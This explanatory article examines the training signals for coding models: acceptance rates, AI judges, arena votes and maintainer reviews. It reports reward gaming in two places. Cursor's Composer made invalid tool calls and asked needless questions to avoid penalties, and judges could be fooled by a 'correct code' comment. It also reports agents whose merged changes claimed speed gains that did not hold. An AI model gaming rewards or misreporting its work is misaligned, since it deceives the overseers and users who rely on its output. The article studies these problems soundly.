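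The benchmark also shows how easily researchers can lose preferences about style when they turn choices into tests. Chi and colleagues began with 2,672 edits that 458 users had accepted. They kept those in Python and JavaScript, then dropped near-duplicates, trivial changes and stylistic requests such as adding a comment, which left about 470. Five programmers wrote suitable tests for 109 of these, discarding requests that were still too ambiguous. Translations into other languages brought the total to 540. The requests come from real work, but the benchmark measures whether an edit does what those five programmers thought the user meant. A company that trained on problems like these would learn little about how many comments its users want in their code.

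### Running both programs before voting

*BigCodeArena* addresses a weakness of votes based on reading by letting voters run the code. A user types a request on a website, and two unnamed models each write a program. The site runs both programs and shows the results at the same time. The user can try the programs, edit their code and run them again before voting for one, a tie or "both bad". Voters can also use optional labels to judge qualities such as correctness and maintainability separately. Researchers have since compared those labels with AI judges' verdicts.

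Over five months the site gathered 14,123 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two requests in which the code had run. To add to the public's votes, they recruited 15 volunteers, four-fifths of whom had a master's degree or a doctorate. They concede that they "do not have much knowledge of the public annotators", and the data don't show whether a typical vote came from a senior engineer or a student trying out a game.

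Users mostly judged what they could see. Web design made up 36% of requests and games another 16%. In one conversation, a user tested whether an event planner would save an event, then complained that it looked boring and asked for more emojis and brighter colours. Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which people interacted with a running program, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Thirty seconds is long enough to notice a broken button but probably too short to try unusual input. The site also told models to put each program in a single, self-contained file, so the code never had to fit into an existing project.

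People can still correct a judgement by running the code. In the researchers' example, the code for two photo galleries looks equally reasonable, but when both run, one shows a working grid of pictures and the other plainly falls short. The researchers didn't ask a separate group of people to vote without running the programs, but they tested AI judges with and without the results of running the code. GPT-4o matched people's votes 54.6% of the time from the code alone and 63.8% when it also received the output and screenshots. Most of the other judges improved too, though InternVL3-78B, an open model, fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. Since the voters had seen the programs run, a judge with the same information should agree with them more often, whether or not the voters were right.

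Two experts who ran the programs behind a sample of 470 public votes agreed with the voters 80% and 86% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83%). But the experts had at most ten minutes and judged the same visible behaviour as the voters, so they may have missed the same hidden faults.

### Acceptance as a reward

Most coding tools show one suggestion at a time and record what happens to it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a simple way to train on these records in an open-source system. A suggestion counts as accepted if the developer presses Tab within 10 seconds and as rejected otherwise, so training needs no reward model. But the 10-second limit would probably count some careful readers as rejecting code they were about to accept, since half the people who chose the lower proposal in Copilot Arena took longer than 9 seconds.

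Cursor trains its Tab feature on acceptance with a policy gradient method, which follows the formula

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the developer's code, $a$ is the suggestion, $R$ is its reward and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model makes that suggestion. The formula shows how to change the model's weights, $\theta$, to raise the average reward, $J$. Suggestions with high rewards become more likely. The average must be over suggestions from the current model, so Jackson and colleagues release a new version, collect responses for up to two hours and update it again. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of each suggestion.

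The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so developers accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of work. Tab had mainly learned to withhold suggestions that developers would have rejected. This helps developers who are distracted by bad suggestions, but it isn't evidence that the accepted code got better.

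According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It therefore began to count accepted and retained characters, a measure of how much suggested code stays in the developer's work. This measure favours longer suggestions. Version B of the port function has about ten times as many characters as version A, so keeping B adds about ten times as much to the total.

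GitHub says it uses acceptance and retention to decide which model to release, while its reinforcement learning rewards quality, relevance and helpfulness. An early version of that training produced longer completions with too many comments, which earned reward without helping anyone. GitHub then penalised unnecessary comments. Developers' behaviour may have helped reveal the problem, but someone at the company still had to decide which comments were unnecessary.

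### Persistence, complaints and gaming

Cursor turns billions of tokens of interaction into rewards for training Composer, its model for longer tasks, and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, training Composer 1.5 this way increased the rate at which its edits stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with cheating with real users than on a benchmark, because users are trying to get something done and will object.

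Composer nevertheless found two ways to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward because Composer would otherwise have made far fewer edits.

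The second case matters for the port function, because the best response to the original request would be a question about the missing entry. A reward based on edits can't easily distinguish questions prompted by an ambiguous request from questions asked to avoid blame. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, so it had to decide how much asking was reasonable.

GitHub first trained its feature for suggesting a developer's next edit on internal pull requests, which are sets of changes submitted for review, but the model tended not to edit unfinished code. Pull requests record the final result and omit abandoned attempts and the order of edits. GitHub then trained the model on editing sessions from internal volunteers, so the first approach that worked taught it the norms of GitHub's own staff. When outside developers used the feature, some thought it made too many suggestions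 and others wanted more. GitHub compares this disagreement to the old argument over tabs and spaces and says "there's no universal preference".

### What a signal can miss

These signals record different moments in the life of the same code:

| Signal | What it can register | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two suggestions | One looked better, or the first looked good enough | Whether either was correct |
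| Acceptance | The suggestion seemed worth having | Whether the developer read it or planned to rewrite it |
| Retention after some minutes | The developer hasn't deleted the code | Whether anyone has tried it on unusual input |
| Edits and undos | What the developer changed or rejected | Whether the code was bad or the plan changed |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | A fault or annoyance that the user noticed | Hidden faults, and users who give up without complaining |
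| Vote after running both programs | Crashes, missing features and appearance | Inputs nobody tried |

Developers come closest to explaining their choice when they edit the code they accepted. If a developer accepts version B and then deletes its four comments, which make up about a third of its characters, a company that kept the edited version could see exactly what the developer disliked. A retention score would also fall, but it would fall by about as much if the developer had deleted the type test and some of the docstring instead.

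None of these signals measures how much work a change takes months later. Suppose a misspelt entry causes trouble on average 100 days after a developer accepts version B, and is equally likely to do so at any hour. The chance of trouble within the first hour is $1 - e^{-1/2400}$, or about 0.04%. Of 10,000 developers who accepted B, about four would discover the problem in time to complain to Composer within the hour, and the rest would look satisfied.

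Waiting a month would catch about 26% of these failures, but the policy gradient formula requires responses to the current model. At one new version every five hours, Cursor could have released 480 more by the hundredth day. A company could still use late evidence to make preference pairs or to choose between models. But it would first have to trace the failure to the original suggestion, and the engineer who finds the wrong port may be a colleague who never saw that suggestion. Chi and colleagues hope to measure code persistence in Copilot Arena, and following accepted code over longer periods requires methods other than counting keystrokes.

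### Who the users are

Not everyone who uses coding tools is a professional programmer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It covers how people work with the tool and does not describe training data. A model inferred the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions from clues such as file names and vocabulary, but not from the fact that the user was coding. Computing and mathematical jobs were the largest group, followed by business and finance; arts, design and media; management; and science. Outside computing and mathematics, management, sales and legal occupations were growing fastest.

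These users can be good judges of what a program should do. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows which rules a reconciliation script must enforce and notices when it mishandles the end of the month. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had firm evidence of success, such as passing tests or an explicit confirmation, 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. But Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

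Users also left most of the details to the model, making about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which code to write. Comments and error handling are mostly decisions about how to do it. The accountant may keep a script full of catch-all clauses only because the totals were right. A company that treated this as approval of the error handling would reinforce the model's own habits.

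### Are users a fairer source of norms than paid raters?

There is a good case for having models learn style from users. Users aren't told to look for sufficient comments, as NVIDIA's raters were, and they choose code while working in projects where the existing code shows the local conventions. A model could learn from them to comment heavily in one project and sparsely in another. Users also come from a wider range of occupations than the software engineers hired to rate code, and they have to use the code they accept.

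However, the users whose choices a company may use don't represent all its users. GitHub has trained on data from individual Copilot plans since 24 April 2026 unless the user opts out, but not on data from Business and Enterprise plans, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* reports that the data include suggestions that users accepted or modified. GitHub also exempts students and teachers who have the Pro plan for free, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that using data from Microsoft employees had raised acceptance rates in earlier tests.

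The exemptions protect confidential code, but they also remove from the data many of the teams that maintain software for years. Among the remaining users, someone who codes all day produces far more data than someone who codes once a week, and people who dislike a tool's style may stop using it and produce none. Unlike paid raters, users receive no money for judging code and may not realize they are doing so when they press Tab to accept a suggestion.

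A company can also choose its raters. It can hire engineers who have spent years maintaining servers, show them what version B does with a misspelt entry, and pay them for the hour it takes to think about it. It can't choose who presses Tab to accept a suggestion. Users are the fairer judges of things that mainly affect them, such as how often a tool interrupts them or how much it writes. Much of the harm from poor error handling, tests and structure falls on other people, so a well-chosen panel of maintainers would judge those more fairly, provided the company didn't pay them to hurry.

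Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, which could let a team's habits outweigh the average user's. Even then, the developer who accepts the port function may not be the one on call when the server starts on the wrong port.

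## Where AI judges and developers disagree

Training a coding model takes far more judgments of code than maintainers or users can supply, so companies often have an AI judge compare or score the programs instead. If the judge values something more than developers do, the coding model learns the judge's preference. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI judges substitute for developers, using a method called TRACE.

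### Thirteen judges against real choices

The researchers collected about 500 choices between two pieces of code in each of three settings: completions from Copilot Arena, edits developers requested in their editor, and answers to coding questions on Chatbot Arena. For completions, they kept only cases where the developer accepted the second proposal, because people who accept the first may never have looked at the second. The 13 judges were language models and reward models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and several models trained specifically to judge.

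The language models compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Mittal and colleagues report that the best judges agreed with developers only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than guessing would. That range covers only the pairs on which a judge gave a valid answer and kept to it after the swap. The published percentages imply how many pairs those were:

| Setting | Best judge | Pairs with a stable verdict | Match with the developer on those pairs | Match between annotators and the developer |
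|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 408 of 500 | 68.1% | 83.3% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 181 of 500 | 67.4% | 70.0% |
| Edits | Skywork Critic | 285 of 500 | 56.1% | 66.7% |

Atla Selene 1, a model trained to judge, looks almost as good for chat as Claude Sonnet 4 does for completions, but it gave a usable verdict on just over a third of the pairs. If unstable verdicts count as failures, the best judge for chat was GPT-5 mini, which picked the developer's choice in both orders 57.6% of the time. For edits, the best judge's score of 56.1% may be luck. If all 13 judges had guessed, the best would have scored that well about one time in six.

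The last column gives a rough ceiling for the judges, based on how often the majority of a group of annotators matched the original user. Each setting had only 30 pairs, so the true rate for edits could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 81%. But people clearly have trouble predicting a stranger's choice too, so it would be unfair to expect 100% from a judge. Compared with the annotators, the judges fell furthest behind on completions and were nearly level on chat.

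### What the judges weighed differently

To explain the disagreements, TRACE uses a list of qualities on which two options can differ. GPT-4o described the differences it found in batches of examples, and three engineers explained their choices on 30 examples from each setting. A model then merged these descriptions and explanations into ten items per setting, such as "explicitness and clarity". GPT-5.1 marked which option in each pair was better on each item. As before, it saw each pair in both orders, and an item counted as a tie if the answer changed.

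Mittal and colleagues then fitted one logistic regression to the developers' choices and a separate one to each judge's. In simplified form, the regression is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{first option chosen})}{P(\text{second option chosen})} = \sum_i b_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the first option is better on item $i$, −1 if the second is better, and 0 for a tie. The coefficient $b_i$ shows how strongly an advantage on that item goes with being chosen when the other items are equal. Subtracting the developers' coefficient from a judge's gives the gap between them. Eight of the 30 items had a significant gap when the judges were pooled.

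For completions, AI judges gave more weight than developers did to "functional and logical alignment" (whether the code seems to do what is expected) and less to clarity. GPT-5's coefficient was 0.57 higher than the developers' for alignment and 0.50 lower for clarity. The paper's example of clarity is a variable called `user_count` instead of `uc`. So developers would probably prefer version A of the port function to version C, which has uninformative names, more strongly than GPT-5 would. Mittal and colleagues suggest that clarity may depend on information a judge doesn't have, such as a team's conventions.

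In chat, AI judges gave more weight than users to explanation and less to detail specific to the user's problem. GPT-5's coefficient for explanation was 0.355 higher than users'. If users were evenly split between versions A and B, and GPT-5 differed from them only in giving this extra weight to B's docstring and comments, it would choose B 59% of the time. With the drift penalty of 0.1 from the earlier examples, a coding model trained on those choices could end up writing B 97% of the time.

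In one of the paper's edit examples, the developer chose the option with less robust code and more comments, while the judge chose more robust code with fewer comments. This developer might want one version's code with the other's docstring. The example seems to support the complaint that models learn needless defensive checks from training, but it is a single case, and none of the 13 judges differed significantly from developers on robustness, one of the ten items for edits.

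Some of these gaps may be due to chance. With 13 judges and 30 items, there are 390 comparisons, so about 20 would look significant at the usual 5% level even if judges and developers weighed everything identically. Mittal and colleagues found 35. The gaps in clarity and functional alignment for completions are more convincing, because each appeared in four or five judges and always in the same direction. But the test for each judge treats the developers' coefficient as exact, even though it is estimated from only about 500 choices. If the developers' coefficient for clarity came out too high by chance, every judge would seem to undervalue clarity.

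### Verdicts that depend on the order

An AI judge's verdict can change when two programs swap places, which different norms can't explain. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this position bias in 26 judges, using 5,352 pairs with a known right answer. The judges had to pick the correct program, repair or test from each pair. Moving the right answer from one position to the other changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second option in all three tasks, while Qwen3-32B was more accurate on new programs when the right answer came first and on repairs when it came second.

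Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected by the order of the programs and the most accurate at picking the working one, at 82%. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the working program 80% of the time and matched developers' choices of completion 68% of the time. The tasks are too different to compare these figures directly, but a judge that can usually find the working program may still be poor at predicting which completion a developer will choose.

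The judges' relative performance also depended on which model had written the code. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the judges were responding partly to coding style or formatting.

A company can have an AI judge compare each pair of programs in both orders and keep only the verdicts that agree. This doubles the number of comparisons and discards pairs on which developers did have a preference. Scoring each program separately avoids the problem of order but can produce many ties. When Jiang and colleagues had ten judges score programs this way on a five-point scale, about half the pairs tied.

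### The same program with different comments

Comments and variable names don't affect what a program does, but they can affect whether a judge calls it correct. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 200 problems from beginners' programming contests in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each. They removed the comments, made six kinds of change that left the program's behaviour alone, and asked judges whether each version was correct. These are the shares of Python programs that two of the judges accepted:

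| Change | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, wrong programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 63.2% | 18.7% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% | 53.2% | 13.2% |
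| Variable names replaced with random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 31.0% |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |
| Unused function added | 77.7% | 32.8% | 60.7% | 19.8% |

Both models date from 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current judges. Still, adding the comment "correct code" to programs made both models accept more of them, whether or not they were correct. If a company rewarded a coding model for programs that such a judge accepted, the model could get more reward by adding the comment to everything it wrote.

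The result for random names is stranger, since hardly any programmer would want `total_sum` replaced with 24 random letters. In a further test on Gemini 2.0 Flash, random names of at least two letters raised acceptance, and longer names raised it more. Adding eight unused functions raised the share of wrong programs the model accepted from 36.5% to 53%. So a judge's biases aren't always human preferences learned in training.

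Comments that described a different task caused the largest drop in the share of correct programs that both models accepted. A human reviewer might also object to such comments, because they can mislead whoever changes the code later. But the models' task was to decide whether the program worked.

Moon and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before giving its verdict. This reduced some of the effects, but average accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.75%. Another remedy is to remove comments before judging, as Liu and colleagues did in their study of developers. When Jiang and colleagues tried this with 12 judges, average accuracy fell slightly, from 70.3% to 69.3%, although Claude Sonnet 4 did a little better without comments. A judge that isn't given the comments also can't help a company train a model to comment well.

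### Judges tested in 2026

Later experiments have had conflicting results on whether comments still mislead the best models. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models. It also cites a study in which comments with false safety claims stopped models from detecting vulnerabilities.

Information outside the code still has a large effect on models' verdicts. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) reported how eight models judged whether code was vulnerable when only the surrounding text changed. The models' results shifted by an average of 18.4% when the stated author changed, 23.5% when an earlier verdict changed, and 33.2% when the task was reworded. The models mostly became more or less willing to report a problem, without getting better at telling safe code from vulnerable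 code. Some switched their verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual vulnerability.

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) found similar effects from adding cues to a judge's prompt without changing the code. The judge's accuracy rose or fell depending on whether the cues favoured the right answer. In a task that involved choosing between tests, distracting text cut a GPT judge's accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%.

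A company can leave authors' names and irrelevant text out of the prompts it gives an AI judge. But a coding agent often finishes with a message about its own work, and a claim that all the tests pass could influence the judge in the same way as an earlier verdict.

Position bias hasn't disappeared either. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that when comparing summaries of ordinary text, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured whichever came second, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was barely affected by order. These results may not carry over to code, but they suggest that a company has to test the judge it plans to use.

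AI judges give much more consistent answers to narrow questions. *SWE Atlas* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 check 510 rubric items five times each, and all five answers were identical for 99.2% of the items. A question such as "does `read_port` report a missing entry?" leaves little room for taste, though taste can still affect how the items are weighted.

An AI judge can also be consistently wrong. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), a judge assessed attempts to combine two sets of changes to the same code. On 292 labelled cases, it accepted none of the attempts that people had rejected, though it also rejected about a third of the good ones. But it accepted four of five other attempts that failed a simple mechanical check of the code's structure. Software can do that check more cheaply and reliably than a language model.

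Combining several AI judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) gave the same wrong programs to three small open models, which accepted 26%, 45% and 60% of them. Requiring all three to approve would still let through 16% of the wrong programs, compared with about 7% if their mistakes were independent.

### When the developer may be the worse guide

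Researchers usually count a mismatch with people's choices as the judge's error. That makes sense if the people chose carefully, but many didn't. If a share $u$ of the choices are effectively coin flips, a judge that predicts all the others perfectly will match only

$$1 - \frac{u}{2}$$

of them. With 40% coin flips, the highest score it could expect is 80%. Training a judge to match such choices more closely may also teach it to overlook qualities that a quick choice leaves out.

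*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on BigCodeArena votes, which people cast after running two programs. Qwen2.5-VL-32B matched 60.4% of the votes, and Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, matched 57.7%. Voters could also declare a tie, so a judge that always chose the first program would have matched about 45%.

Li and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare Qwen's reasons with the votes on a fifth of the data and write guidance about what people valued. Adding the guidance to Qwen's instructions raised its accuracy on the remaining votes to 64.4%. The guidance was to "weigh correctness and UI/UX design most heavily" and to treat maintainability and explainability as secondary. This is a sensible way to predict the votes, since most voters tried the programs only briefly and none had to maintain them. But it could make the judge a worse source of reward for training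 models to write code that a team will keep for years.

Either the judges or the developers could be at fault for the gaps that Mittal and colleagues found. On clarity in completions, the developer is probably the better guide, having known the project and looked beyond the first proposal before choosing. It is less clear who is right about functional alignment. A developer who chooses in a few seconds may not check what the code does, so perhaps judges are right to give functional alignment more weight. But the judges also only read the code, as did GPT-5.1 when it decided which option was functionally better.

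The paper's example of a completion shows how hard these disagreements are to settle. For each day, the code had to count how many days in a row, up to and including that day, a share price had been no higher than it was that day. The developer chose a version that set the first day's result separately, but five of the eight judges with a stable verdict preferred a loop that handled every day the same way. The developer's version makes the starting case explicit, while the other has less code to maintain. The paper doesn't report testing either version.

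Chat users who prefer a short explanation may just want to get on with their work, while a colleague who inherits the code might want a longer one. But Kaufman and colleagues' results on comments suggest that more explanation isn't always better for the colleague either.

Researchers could test the two explanations on pairs where the developer and a stable judge disagree. They would ask the developer what the code was supposed to do, write tests for it, and show both options to the project's other maintainers without revealing who chose which. If the developer's choice did better on the tests and the maintainers preferred it, the company should correct the judge. If the judge's choice did better on both counts, training the judge to agree with developers' quick choices would be a mistake.

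## What happens to the code after it is accepted

When a developer and an AI judge prefer different programs, people who deal with the code later can help show who was right. The first are maintainers, who decide whether a change goes into a shared project and will probably have to fix any bad code they let in.

### Passing the tests without being ready to merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with a full review. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js (a JavaScript library) and hypothesis (a Python testing tool). The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests, which the agent never saw, 38% of the time.

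METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged none of them ready to merge. Every attempt had at least three of the five kinds of fault they looked for:

| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core behaviour missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
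| Formatting or typing errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

The attempts that passed had about as many faults as those that failed, apart from faults in core behaviour. But only four passed. Even if half of all passing attempts were good enough to merge, there would be about a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four was. The reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. They estimated that the four would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on an average task.

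One of the four shows what such a fault can look like. The task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji made of several parts. The agent's version passed all 26 tests, but it checked the types of all three arguments, which METR called redundant, and counted the characters itself although the library already had a function for that. Programmers have long disagreed about who should check a function's input, and a reader who didn't know the library might well have preferred the agent's version.

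### Maintainers review patches without knowing who wrote them

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed changes) for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR counted any patch that failed the tests as a rejection.

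The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had really merged. They weren't told which patches were which, though they may have recognised some. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR used that figure as the standard for the models:

$$\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{\text{share of problems with a patch the maintainer would merge}}{0.68}$$

A model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of problems has an adjusted merge rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the share of problems on which the models passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed.

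The adjustment treats every rejection of a human patch as noise. Some patches may have been rejected because the project's standards have risen since it merged them, in which case dividing by 0.68 makes the models look better than they are. On the other hand, the human patches had usually been revised through rounds of review, while each model had one attempt, so METR says it isn't comparing people and models on equal terms.

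Experienced maintainers judging changes to their own projects approved only 68% of the human patches that those projects had already accepted. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so they mostly objected to the last details. If maintainers of one project differ this much over finished work, a company can't expect to collect a single "maintainer's preference".

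Maintainers gave one main reason for rejecting each patch: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Some patches that passed the tests still had functional faults, but the models often differed in quality. Claude Opus 4 improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly in cases where the older model had failed the tests and the newer model's patches were rejected only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved the quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

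METR's "quality" category combines needlessly verbose code with code that ignores the project's own standards. Almost any team might object to the verbosity, but another project might welcome code that breaks the conventions of this one. The gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate was 18 percentage points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest's gap may be larger because models find its conventions harder to follow or because its reviewer was stricter, but with only one reviewer there is no way to tell which.

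METR made the review more lenient by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault its staff had found in 14 of the 15 attempts they reviewed in 2025. There is also weak evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than test results, but the difference was no longer significant when METR looked only at models that were the best available at release.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training. A model that remembered the merged fix would probably write something the project's maintainers liked, so contamination could make the gap look smaller than it is. OpenAI has also warned that tests taken from a project's own changes can be too strict, because they were written to check one particular solution. That doesn't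 seem to have mattered much here, since maintainers who looked at failed patches for 27 problems found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

### When another developer has to extend the code

When reviewers merge code, they are still predicting how easy it will be to maintain. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) measured actual maintenance in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

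The developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes to extend it, and the others took 173, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56). The researchers also found no significant difference in the quality of the extended code or in how productive the developers felt. The experiment had a fair chance of detecting an effect if AI assistance had made the code much harder to work with.

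The result doesn't establish that the two kinds of code were equally maintainable. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in medians runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, and a 38-minute delay is large enough to matter. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase submitted a valid solution. Those who received tangled code may have been more likely to give up, which would hide a difference in maintainability. However, the 24 first-phase solutions that nobody extended had about the same quality scores as the 51 that somebody did, which is some evidence against this.

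Those scores come from CodeHealth, a metric sold by CodeScene, where Borg works. It deducts points for patterns that make code hard to follow and averages the result over all the files, giving larger files more weight, so it doesn't penalise a program for being long. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines, roughly 90% of them documentation comments, tests and a large styling library, and got the second-highest score in the first phase. Nobody working without AI added more than 660 lines. A rater who equates thoroughness with quality could also rate such a program highly, even though the next developer would have to search through it for the small part that matters.

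The first phase took place in late 2024, when participants used assistants such as GitHub Copilot but still directed the work themselves. They could remove a needless check before anyone else saw it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about developers who use AI than about agents that write a whole change on their own.

### Agents' changes in open-source projects

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed code from five coding agents after real projects merged it, and found that it needed no more follow-up work per line than human code. The agents differed widely in how often projects later reverted (undid) their changes. Compared with human changes, the odds of a revert were half as high for the best agent and 1.31 times as high for the worst. If, hypothetically, projects reverted 2% of human changes, they would revert about 1% of the best agent's changes and 2.6% of the worst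 agent's.

The study suggests that agents may write conservative, formulaic code or that people may give them small, well-defined tasks, but it can't separate the two explanations. The same problem affects comparisons between agents, because each has different users. Claude Code's changes, for example, had a median size about eight times that of the other groups and contained more warning signs of security problems.

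*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) shows how much size can distort such comparisons. It counted quality issues in agents' merged bug fixes. OpenAI's Codex had 456 issues and Claude Code had 69, but issues per thousand changed lines did not differ significantly between agents. Cursor's 331 issues came from 40 fixes, with 233 in a single fix.

Projects can also merge a change without finding out whether it works. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, reran 30 merged changes in which agents had claimed to make software faster. Eighteen met the researchers' requirements, three fell short of the claim, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that the tests didn't cover. A maintainer reading the change may overlook such an input, such as a missing entry in a configuration file, as easily as a paid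 rater does. Acceptance by a maintainer is better evidence than acceptance by someone outside the project, but it also needs checking.

### More code, and more of it sent back

Within companies, much of this checking happens in code review, where a colleague reads a change before it goes into the product. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied code review with records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The August version of their paper covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as code changes and meetings, between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that hadn't yet.

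After firms adopted coding agents, they produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. The number of issues they resolved, meaning tasks finished and put into use, did not rise significantly, and the estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that the issues had become larger. Reviews took longer, contained more comments and more often ended in a request for changes. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the August version, the share of reviews ending in such a request rose by 12 percentage points from 13%.

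Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November, with data from 655 firms up to August 2026. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the increase in lines of code is now 44%, and resolved issues rose by 13.7%, a result the revised paper treats as borderline. The August version had ruled out an increase in resolved issues that large, so the claim that agents add nothing to finished work no longer looks safe. But resolved issues still grew less than a third as much as lines of code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, an economics paper on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found a similar pattern. Successive AI tools raised the number of commits by a cumulative 180% but the number of projects by only 50%.

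Needless code could account for part of the difference. Version B of the port function has many more lines than version A, though both resolve the same request. But needless code can't be the main explanation, because the number of pull requests rose almost as much as the number of lines, and the August data showed no significant change in the size of pull requests.

Reviewers may be asking for more changes because the code is worse or because they have become stricter. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that their company had started to require senior approval for AI-generated code after it caused outages. Such a rule would lengthen reviews even if the code were as good as before. The comparison between firms assumes that early and late adopters would have developed alike without the tools, so a firm that changed its review rules when it bought the tools would distort the result.

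Woodruff also reports that bug reports per developer did not change significantly in the revised data, and that reviewers already knew the code in 82.8% of reviews. People who know the code may be spending their own time catching faults and sending the code back. Bug reports wouldn't show whether code that works now will be hard to change later.

### Which part of training is responsible?

If models write code that maintainers don't want, the raters' preferences are only one possible cause. The models may have picked up the habit from their pretraining code, or kept it because it never made a test fail. The prompt may have been wrong, or the agent may have lacked information about the project's conventions. None of these studies compares models that differ only in their preference data, so they can't show how much of the problem comes from raters.

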